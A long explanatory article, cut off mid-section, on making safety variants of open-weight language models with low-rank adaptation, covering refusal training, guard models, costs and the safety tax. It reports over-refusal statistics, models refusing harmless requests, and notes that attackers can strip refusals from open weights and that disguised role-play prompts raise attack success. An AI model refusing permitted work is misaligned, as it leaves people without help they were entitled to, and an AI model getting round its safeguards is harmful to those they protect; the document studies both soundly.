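# Low-Rank Adaptation for Safety Variants of Open Models: Cost, Retraining and Loss of Safety

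## Open models, safety training and safety variants

A large language model writes text by predicting one word fragment after another. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

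Most open-weight chat models already refuse some harmful requests when released. A company, school or ministry that wants firmer or different refusals can train the model further. The result is a safety variant, a version of an open model given extra training to refuse or detect harmful content. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which lowers the cost of training by freezing the original model and training only a small add-on called an adapter.

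### How a model learns to answer, and to refuse

Developers train a chat model in stages, starting with pretraining, which takes by far the most computing. The model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of general text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and skills such as programming. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports training on trillions of word fragments, which took 2.1 million hours of processor time for the larger of the two models. A model that has only been pretrained writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions. It may well follow a question with more questions, because a lot of text on the web does.

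Instruction training teaches the model to answer requests. The developer collects requests paired with good answers and continues the training on them, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage mostly draws out and formats abilities that the model already has. A further round usually uses comparisons, in which people pick the better of two answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then shifts the chat model towards answers that score well. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) also describes a popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the compared pairs.

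Training teaches a model to refuse only if the data contain refusals. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's original LLaMA on general instructions alone, then read its responses to 50 malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe. Adding a few hundred examples of safe responses to 20,000 ordinary examples made the model much less harmful.

Safety training largely uses the same methods as other training but with different data, and developers tend to run the two together. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipe uses 2.1 million supervised fine-tuning examples, about 11,000 of them from one safety dataset, and 150,000 preference pairs. OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss, filtering hazardous biological material out of the pretraining text and later training the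 models to reason about its written safety policies before they answer.

The institute publishes OLMo 3 at every stage of training, so outsiders can measure how each stage affects its refusals. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter version harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set. The model gave harmful answers 39.0% of the time after pretraining alone and 3.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then raised the rate, and it was 3.9% in the finished model, after reinforcement learning.

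The 39% figure probably makes the pretrained-only model look safer than it is. The test counts an answer as harmful only if it gives real help with the request, so off-topic answers don't count. One OLMo 3 version that received general reinforcement learning straight after pretraining scored worse, at 55.7%. The versions differ in their data as well as their methods, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the LLaMA result that models also get better at carrying out harmful requests as they get better at doing what people ask.

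An aligned model is a chat model that has been through all of this training and both follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Safety variants usually start from an aligned model.

### What changes when the weights are public

A developer that hosts its own model can supplement safety training by screening requests and answers, watching for misuse, closing accounts, and withdrawing a model that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts itself, made the model excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, so the company restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the model or publish a better one, but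 existing copies would still work.

OpenAI concedes in its model card that, after release, determined attackers can remove the model's refusals with further training, and that the company can neither add protections nor revoke access. It also warns businesses that they may need extra safeguards to match those in its hosted products.

Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this. A safety variant protects people who use it as its maker intended, such as pupils on a school's system or a bank's customers, but it cannot stop someone who has the weights and wants harmful answers from removing its safeguards.

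### Chat models that refuse and guard models that filter

Safety variants come in two forms. One is a chat model with extra training in refusing harmful requests. The other is a guard model, which does not talk to the user. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard as a model placed before or after a chat model to label each prompt or response as safe or harmful. If a user asks how to steal patients' records from a hospital database, the guard can block the question before it reaches the chat model, or the answer before it reaches the user.

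*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) describes a University of Michigan project that built both a chat model and a safety grader for conversations with children aged 7 to 11. To make the chat model, KIDLlama, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on 22,097 exemplary answers to children's questions, then applied a round of reinforcement learning. They used LoRA to train the grader, KIDGuardLlama, which rates answers for child safety on a five-point scale. It learned to imitate a much larger model's grades and matches them exactly about 80% of the time.

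The choice between the forms is partly practical. A guard works with any chat model, so its owner doesn't have to retrain each one, as *SaplingGuard* (2026) points out. But it is a separate program that has to read every message, and whoever controls the computer can switch it off. Refusals built into the chat model's own weights are included in every copy, and removing them takes at least some work.

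Large developers make many of the best-known guards, usually on top of their own open models. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists Meta's Llama Guard 3 (built on Llama 3.1), Google's ShieldGemma (Gemma 2) and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (Qwen3). The Allen Institute for AI based its WildGuard on a model from Mistral. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these guards as a starting point for a smaller organisation's own safety system. Smaller makers also train variants from scratch or nearly so. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) documents a one-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese whose safety training used LoRA.

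### Why the developer's own safety training may not fit

A developer has to choose one set of refusals for the whole world. Some of its users will need something else.

A company may need to detect content that isn't generally dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site screening out fake reviews. A guard with a fixed list of harms has no category for either, and adding new rules to its prompt helps only to a limited extent. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested this with Llama Guard and the content policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard raised fewer false alarms under Bluesky's rules than under its own, but it still did worse than the ordinary chat model from which Meta had made it.

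Schools have a different problem, because the right answer depends on the pupil's age. According to *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025), Aila, a lesson-planning tool for teachers, has to produce material on the effects of cannabis and the law around it for pupils aged 11 to 16. A model that refuses any request containing the word "cannabis" can't do this. *CR4T* (2026) also warns that refusals may discourage adolescents from seeking help. When Arif and colleagues put children's questions to 13 general-purpose models without mentioning the child's age, 84% of the responses about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. A single, strict judge model graded the responses, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain.

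The results of the same experiment are also an argument against retraining. Adding a sentence telling the models that they were talking to a child aged 7 to 11 costs nothing, and it raised every model's score above 3.8 out of 5, with the best reaching 4.98. Human annotators still preferred KIDLlama to that best model, each choosing it in 53 to 56 of 90 comparisons, a real but modest advantage. It is probably worth trying the instruction before building a variant.

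Countries differ in language and in what gives offence. Tasawong and colleagues found that ShieldGemma let through a prompt assuming that all Indonesians are Muslim. They also note that Buddhist bathing rites open the Songkran festival in Myanmar but close it in Thailand. A translated English dataset will not contain this kind of detail. Models vary greatly in how much protection they lose outside English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 harmful requests into dozens of languages. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of the English originals and 13.7% of the translations. Qwen3.5-27B complied with less than 1% in both cases, and Llama-3.3-70B complied more often in English. A ministry therefore has to test a model in its own language to find out whether it is less safe there than in English.

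Some newer guards are designed to remove the need for separate variants. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a "controversial" label for content on which reasonable policies differ, with a strict mode that treats such content as unsafe and a loose mode that allows it. Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter guard, goes further by taking the safety concern as a plain-language question. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports that it matches guards nearly seven times its size on text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a whole written policy as input along with the content, so an organisation can change its rules by editing the policy instead of retraining a classifier. But OpenAI acknowledges that this method is slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better, so there is still a case for training one.

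### Measuring refusals in both directions

Researchers test a chat model by sending it a list of harmful requests and classifying its responses. The crudest method is to look for stock phrases. *GradShield* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it contains any of 18 expressions, such as "I cannot" or "unable to", and as a successful attack if it contains none. This method counts nonsense as a successful attack, and dangerous instructions as a refusal if they happen to include the words "do not". Most researchers now use a judge model, a second language model that reads and labels each response, though judge models differ in what they label harmful.

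Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Attack success rate is the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer, and these prompts often disguise the request, for instance as a story or a role-play. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Apertus-v1.5-8B, a Swiss open model, gave harmful answers to 1.8% of plainly worded requests adapted to local cultures and to 24.6% of disguised requests of the same kind.

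Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", where the user wants to stop a computer program. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the training data. Harmful requests contain innocent wording as well as harmful wording, and during safety training the model learns to associate both with refusal.

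A small invented example shows why a tester needs both numbers. Three models each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Discriminates fairly well | 5 | 10 | 5% | 10% |

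On harmful compliance alone, the model that refuses everything is perfect and beats the only one of the three that anybody would want to use. Real traffic makes over-refusal weigh more heavily still, because most requests are harmless. If 100 requests in 10,000 are harmful, the third model gives 5 harmful answers and, should its 10% rate hold for everyday questions, turns away 990 people who asked for nothing wrong. (It might not hold. Test sets concentrate on harmless requests that look suspicious.)

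*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two rates. On one set of prompts, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of the harmless requests and complied with 29.71% of the harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones, so heavy refusal evidently doesn't guarantee safety. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed under 1% on both measures, so heavy refusal evidently isn't necessary for safety either.

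Newer models show the same pattern. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B complied with none of the original English requests and Qwen3.5-27B with 0.5%, but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless look-alikes and Qwen3.5-27B only 3.5%. Human reviewers agreed with just 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of those refusals were presumably right. But both models faced the same prompts, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

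Guard models make the same two errors when they let harmful text through or block harmless text. A variant of either form has to keep both error rates low, including after it is deployed. Its maker therefore needs to know how much the variant costs to train and test, what happens to it when the developer releases a new version of the base model, and how a model can lose refusals it has learned.

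## How low-rank adaptation works and what one training run costs

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The model represents text as lists of numbers, and each layer multiplies those lists by its matrices and passes the results to the next layer. Full fine-tuning can change every number in the matrices. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way therefore requires keeping track of 8 billion changing numbers, and it produces a second complete model to store.

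Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed a cheaper method in *LoRA*. They suspected that the change a model needs for a new task is far simpler than the model, and could therefore be represented by much smaller matrices.

### Two thin matrices beside a frozen one

Take one weight matrix, W, with d rows and k columns. It turns an input x, a list of k numbers, into an output Wx, a list of d numbers. LoRA freezes W and adds a second path beside it, consisting of a matrix A with r rows and k columns and a matrix B with d rows and r columns. The layer's output h becomes

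h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

The number r is the rank, and most users set it between 8 and 64. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, A reduces the 4,096 numbers of the input to 16, and B expands those 16 into 4,096 corrections, which the layer adds to its ordinary output. The corrections depend only on those 16 numbers, so across all inputs the adapter can change the output in only 16 independent directions.

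During training, the program compares the model's prediction with the desired answer and calculates how a small change to each number in A and B would affect the error. It uses these values, called gradients, to adjust A and B while leaving W unchanged.

A starts out with random numbers and B with zeros. Their product is therefore zero, and before the first training step the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. A safety variant thus starts with all the refusals of the aligned model beneath it. (Setting both matrices to zero would not work. The gradient for each depends on the other, so neither would ever change.)

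The constant α sets the strength of the correction. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the formula divides α by r. The product BA is a sum of r simple pieces, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average, whose expected size after the first step does not depend on the rank. A developer can then try another rank without finding a new learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step. At high ranks, dividing by r can shrink the updates too much, so some developers divide by the square root of r instead.

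Developers also choose which matrices to adapt. Each layer of a typical model has attention matrices, which move information between words, and larger feed-forward matrices, which process each word separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) found that adapters on all the matrices in each layer could match full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but adapters on two of the attention matrices could not. The number of trained parameters does not explain the difference. Thinking Machines compared two adapters of about a quarter of a billion parameters each, and the one on the feed-forward matrices learned better than the one on the attention matrices. The usual advice now is to adapt all the matrices in every layer.

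### Merging the adapter or keeping it separate

After training, the developer can merge the adapter into the model by replacing W with W + (α/r)BA. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original and runs in ordinary software. The developer can also keep A and B in a separate file and load them alongside the base model. This adds a little calculation to every answer, but lets one copy of the base model serve many purposes. Hu and colleagues estimated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, would take up about 354 gigabytes if stored as one model with 100 adapters, and 35 terabytes if stored as 100 complete models.

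The choice also affects how easily a safety variant can lose its protection. A merged model includes the new refusals in every copy. With a separate adapter, a technician who forgets to load the adapter file runs the base model, which may look much the same in everyday use. But an organisation that runs several variants on one server will probably still want separate adapters, because the saving is so large.

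### Counting the trained parameters

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B contain 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together. That total is 0.78% of the original matrix's size, and it doubles when the rank doubles.

The same rule gives the size of a whole adapter. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the attention matrices in each layer include a 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix and a 1,024 by 4,096 value matrix. A rank-8 adapter on these two needs 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers for the query matrix and 8 × (1,024 + 4,096) = 40,960 for the value matrix. Over 32 layers that comes to 3,407,872, or about 3.4 million, compared with the model's 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, the adapter file is smaller than 7 megabytes.

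Adapting every matrix in every layer, as advised, makes the adapter bigger. At rank 16, an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 42 million trained parameters, roughly 0.5% of the model, and takes up 84 megabytes. For the same settings on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) report 17.4 million parameters and 35 megabytes in *Heirloom*. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) used rank 64 on nine models and trained a larger share of the parameters, between 3.1% and 12.6%.

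### Where the memory saving comes from

The small adapter file is convenient, but the main saving is in memory during training. Full fine-tuning stores four numbers for every parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient, and two used by the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into updates. In Adam, the most common optimiser, these two are running averages of the parameter's recent gradients and of their squares. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) counts four bytes for each number, or 16 bytes per parameter.

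A frozen parameter needs no gradient or optimiser averages, so two bytes are enough to store its value. LoRA still needs the full 16 bytes for each parameter in the adapter, but the adapter has few parameters.

Dettmers and colleagues further reduced the memory needed for the frozen weights with QLoRA, which stores each weight in 4 bits (half a byte). Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the program has to round. It splits the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each block by its largest absolute value, so that every weight lies between −1 and 1. It then replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 fixed values, which lie closer together near zero because most weights are small. To multiply by a layer's matrix, the program converts its weights back to 16 bits. The adapter stays in 16 bits, and training adjusts it to work with the rounded model.

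For an 8-billion-parameter model with the 42-million-parameter adapter counted above, the arithmetic looks like this.

| Method | Frozen weights | Trained weights, gradients and optimiser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | none | 8 billion × 16 bytes = 128 GB | 128 GB |
| LoRA | 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB | 42 million × 16 bytes = 0.7 GB | 16.7 GB |
| LoRA on a 4-bit model | 8 billion × 0.5 bytes = 4 GB | 42 million × 16 bytes = 0.7 GB | 4.7 GB |

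The largest graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most developers train on) in the experiments by Biderman and colleagues had 80 gigabytes of memory. Full fine-tuning of this model would need at least two of them, LoRA would fit on one with plenty of memory to spare, and the 4-bit version would fit on a good gaming card. The frozen weights take up nearly all the memory LoRA still needs, so a smaller adapter saves almost no memory: the 3.4-million-parameter adapter would need 16.1 gigabytes instead of 16.7.

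These totals are minimums. Dettmers and colleagues put the memory for a 4-bit model with 7 billion parameters at about 5 gigabytes, more than the 3.5 gigabytes that half a byte per parameter would give. Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results used to calculate gradients. Activations take more memory when examples are longer or more are processed at once, and LoRA does not remove them. Biderman and colleagues measured training runs on eight GPUs and found that LoRA lowered peak memory by about 40% when they processed few examples at a time, but by only about 15% when they processed more.

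The memory saving matters most when training would otherwise be impossible. By the same paper's estimates, full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs takes 14 gigabytes on each, which most professional cards can hold. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 140 gigabytes on each, more than any of those cards has, while LoRA would need 18.9. Dettmers and colleagues reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, which fits on a single professional GPU.

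### Why the amount of computing falls much less

LoRA needs about two-thirds as much computing as full fine-tuning, even though it changes under 1% of the parameters in these examples. Thinking Machines derive the two-thirds figure by counting the multiplications for one N-by-N matrix as the model processes one token (a word fragment).

Full fine-tuning does three calculations for the matrix W, each taking N² multiplications. It multiplies the input by W to get the output, passes the error signal back through W so that earlier layers can calculate their own gradients, and calculates the gradient of W itself. LoRA skips only the third, because the frozen W is still needed to process the input and to pass the error signal back to the adapters in earlier layers. The adapter adds 6Nr multiplications. With N at 4,096 and r at 16, LoRA takes 33.9 million multiplications in total, or 67% of the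 50.3 million that full fine-tuning takes.

Actual training speed depends on the software and on how the work is divided across machines. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 at 43.1 tokens a second per GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, which shortens a run by about a quarter. Biderman and colleagues, using a standard library they had not tried to speed up, found that LoRA processed about 15% fewer tokens a second than full fine-tuning. LoRA's many small extra multiplications take time to organise, even though they involve little arithmetic. An organisation that already has enough memory for full fine-tuning shouldn't expect LoRA to save it much time.

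### What a low-rank update gives up

An adapter can change a weight matrix along at most r directions, while full fine-tuning makes more complicated changes. Biderman and colleagues compared fully fine-tuned matrices with the originals and found that the differences had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those of typical adapters. Whether this limit matters depends on how much the model has to learn.

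"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less", whose title summarizes its findings, reports experiments on Llama-2-7B that included some very demanding tasks. After training on 20 billion tokens of program code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the problems on a programming test, and the best adapter, at rank 256, solved 22.4%. The results were closer for instruction training on about 100,000 programming questions with answers. Rank 16 reached 35.8% and rank 64 reached 41.7%, while rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at just under 50%. In mathematics, rank 64 was enough to come within two points of full fine-tuning.

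Thinking Machines revisited the first half of that summary in September 2025, using newer Llama and Qwen models and ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, as long as it was applied to all the layers and had enough capacity for the data. In some settings it did worse when each training step used many examples, and raising the rank did not help. In reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer, even rank 1 was enough.

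The company roughly estimates that a network can store about two bits per parameter, and that memorising a dataset takes at most about one bit per token. A set of 5,000 refusals and other answers averaging 200 tokens contains a million tokens, so memorising it takes at most about a million bits. The 3.4-million-parameter adapter can store nearly seven million. By contrast, a rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters and can store about 1.3 billion bits, far fewer than 20 billion tokens of code might require. This crude estimate and the experiments on refusals described in the next section both suggest that capacity is unlikely to limit a safety variant.

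Newer comparisons mostly support LoRA for jobs of this size. O'Neill and colleagues, at the AI company Baseten, trained nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. They measured how well each model predicted held-out answers. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. When a judge model graded the answers in a smaller set of runs, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better. Raising the rank helped up to about 64, but rank 32 did almost as well.

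Only one of these comparisons concerns safety directly. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained 400-million-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 examples. With conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than LoRA. The gap closed when they searched for the best learning rate for each method. They ran this search only on an encoder, a type of model that reads text without writing any, so it is uncertain whether it would close the gap for guards that write out their verdicts. For those guards, training data that taught the LoRA model to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised accuracy by 4 points and brought it level with full fine-tuning. An empty sentence of the same length had no such effect.

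The learning rate probably explains a good part of the disagreement in this literature. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that LoRA is more sensitive than full fine-tuning to its settings, especially the learning rate. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best with a learning rate about 10 times higher than full fine-tuning needs. O'Neill and colleagues put the ratio nearer 33 and recommend a LoRA learning rate of 0.001 for every model size they tested. A developer who reuses the settings from a full fine-tuning run will therefore train the adapter at too low a learning rate and may blame LoRA for the poor results.

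Later results cast more doubt on the claim that LoRA forgets less. In the programming experiment, Biderman and colleagues also tested common sense and school science. After instruction training, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on these tests and the rank-64 adapter 50.9%. But they compared the methods using the learning rate at which each learned the new task best. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, tried a range of rates. For every LoRA version of GPT-2, a small older model, they found a fully fine-tuned version that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. They saw the same pattern when they trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics. Full fine-tuning can also change a model only slightly if the developer lowers the learning rate.

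O'Neill and colleagues likewise found that both methods damaged general instruction-following by similar amounts, and that the damage grew with repeated passes through the same data. None of these experiments measured refusals, but they are a good reason not to assume that an adapter's small size will keep it from changing the rest of a model's behaviour. Models with equal test scores may still differ, since Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures.

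### The price of the run and the price of everything else

A single training run is cheap. Suppose an organisation trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each, making three passes through them, for a total of 7.5 million tokens. LoRA needs about two multiplications and two additions per parameter for each token, or roughly 240 million billion operations. A modern data-centre GPU working at 400 trillion operations a second would finish in 10 minutes. Ordinary software might be several times slower, but even at a tenth of that speed the run would take less than two hours and cost about $5, at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour.

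Larger models cost more to train, but not prohibitively so. Dettmers and colleagues trained their 65-billion-parameter chat model in 24 hours on one professional GPU, which would cost $72 at the same assumed price. Their next-largest model took less than 12 hours on a consumer card. Developers usually need several runs to find good settings, and more to detect small differences. Alderete and colleagues repeated most of their training conditions 15 times with different random starting points, because the result of one run can be due to chance. Fifteen runs of the 8-billion-parameter example would cost only $75.

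The training data can cost far more than the run. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for developers adapting the model built into Apple's devices, recommends 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. If a specialist spends three minutes writing or checking each of 5,000 examples, the work takes 250 hours. At an assumed $30 an hour, that is $7,500, or 1,500 times the price of the run.

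Language models can do some of this work. For the business tasks at Baseten, a model drafted each answer, an evaluator graded it and explained what was wrong, and the model revised it until it passed. But the company first had to build a reliable evaluation with each customer. Free public data needs checking too. Before training, Alderete and colleagues audited a human-labeled safety dataset and found 990 examples with missing prompts and 219 test prompts that also appeared in the training data, 34 of them with a different label.

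Spending more on data is often worthwhile. In all 12 comparisons, O'Neill and colleagues got better results from 10,000 fresh examples than from making twice as many passes through 5,000. But quality can matter more than quantity. Dettmers and colleagues trained a better chatbot on about 9,000 well-chosen conversations than on 450,000 examples from a general collection.

Then the organisation has to test the result. Apple tells developers to design their own evaluation, with people or a larger model grading the answers, and to check the adapter for safety separately. For a safety variant, this includes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Running a fixed list of prompts through a judge model takes little effort. People who can invent new attacks, or judge whether an answer about self-harm is suitable for a ten-year-old, are harder to replace with a program, and their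 pay probably makes up much of the cost.

The classifiers trained by Alderete and colleagues show why skipping this stage would be a mistake. On new prompts from the same source as their training data, all of the classifiers were more accurate than an 8-billion-parameter model given only written instructions. On disguised attacks, they were 8 to 23 points less accurate. They also flagged 27% to 66% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts as unsafe, compared with 2% to 3% for the larger model. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have released a filter that blocks many harmless questions.

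## Training a chat model to refuse harmful requests with an adapter

Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, refuses harmful requests, but not reliably. It is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRA to make a safety variant of Qwen3-4B and documents each step from collecting the data to releasing the result.

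### One variant from start to finish

For the training data, Lee and colleagues took harmful and harmless prompts from SafeChain, a public collection, and had Qwen3-4B write the answers itself. Because the model would otherwise have complied with many of the harmful prompts, they put a note before each of these labelling it harmful and instructing the model to refuse, and left the harmless prompts unchanged. They then checked every answer with Llama Guard 3 and discarded those it labelled unsafe, which were less than 1% of the answers to either kind of prompt.

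Before training, the researchers removed the added instruction, leaving only each harmful prompt and its refusal. The adapter thus learns to give refusals without the instruction that the model could already give with it. When the researchers left the instruction out from the start with the larger Qwen3-8B, keeping only prompts that drew five safe answers out of five, the resulting variant was no safer than the original. Most of the remaining prompts were probably ones that the model already handled well.

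The adapter had rank 32 and covered only the query and value matrices. Training made three passes through the data on two data-centre GPUs. For the smallest model in the family, with 0.6 billion parameters, the whole job took about three hours, including 27 minutes to generate the answers.

Testing has to cover harmful requests, harmless requests that look suspicious, and general ability. These are the results for Qwen3-4B.

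| Test | What it measures | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful answers to harmful requests | 38.2% | 9.6% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful answers to harmful requests | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| WildJailbreak | Harmful answers to disguised requests | 43.0% | 7.5% |
| XSTest | Refusals of harmless requests | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| Four mathematics and science tests | Correct answers, on average | 74.5% | 77.2% |

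The variant is much safer, refuses slightly more harmless requests and reasons at least as well as before. The safety scores hardly changed when the researchers filtered the training answers with WildGuard instead of Llama Guard 3. Because Llama Guard 3 also graded the harmful-request tests, this result makes it less likely that the adapter scored well by learning to give harmful answers that Llama Guard 3 doesn't detect. The researchers tested only single prompts, so anyone planning to use the variant in long conversations should test it in those too.

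Lee and colleagues published the models, the training data and the code. With the data, an organisation with different rules can replace some of the examples and train its own adapter.

### How many safety examples to use, and what kind

Far fewer examples can substantially improve a model's safety. Bianchi and colleagues used LoRA at rank 4 in their early work with LLaMA. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke an AI system, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them as instructions and write safe responses, and reviewed the results by hand. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary ones.

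Harmfulness fell with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. General ability barely changed. On BoolQ, a reading test, the model scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. But with 2,000 examples, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as questions about killing weeds.

The wording of the examples mattered too. Models trained on questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than models trained on instructions did. The training set should probably phrase each kind of harmful request in several ways.

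The training answers also affect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The DirectRefusal dataset pairs 1,000 harmful requests with refusals that all begin with the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!" When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on it with LoRA, over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 37.6%. It reached only 6.8% when they used STAR-1, another set of 1,000 examples, in which a larger model reasons about a safety policy before answering. The two sets also use different prompts, so the answers may not explain the whole difference, but 1,000 nearly identical refusals seem a poor choice of training data.

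### The safety tax

Reasoning models often need extra safety training because learning to reason can weaken their refusals. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, warns that later training stages and training on another model's outputs may also make models less safe. Restoring the refusals can then damage the reasoning, a trade-off that Huang, Hu and colleagues named in *Safety Tax* (2025).

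The starting model was s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. Full fine-tuning ran for five passes over 1,000 safety examples, either from DirectRefusal or from SafeChain, whose refusals contain long reasoning.

| Version of the model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
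| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe, but the model then scored lower on these tests than it had before its reasoning training. SafeChain reduced the scores less but removed only half of the harmful answers.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the number of points a model's reasoning score falls after safety training, or zero if it doesn't fall. In the experiment above, the tax was 30.9 points for DirectRefusal and 7.1 for SafeChain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for losses in any general ability, including programming and conversation.

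Huang and colleagues may have been too pessimistic in concluding that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. The three safest models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* were all reasoning models, including both sizes of gpt-oss, so a developer can evidently produce a model that both reasons and refuses well. But a small organisation cannot repeat the developer's whole training process, so it needs a method that works on a finished model.

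### Adapters against full fine-tuning on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, propose using LoRA to train reasoning models for safety. They used two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. They trained each on DirectRefusal, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, then tested the resulting models on 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Their safety score is the share of responses that Llama Guard 3 judged safe. (The paper's text defines the score the other way round, but in its figures a higher score means a safer model.) They measured reasoning with tests in mathematics, science and programming.

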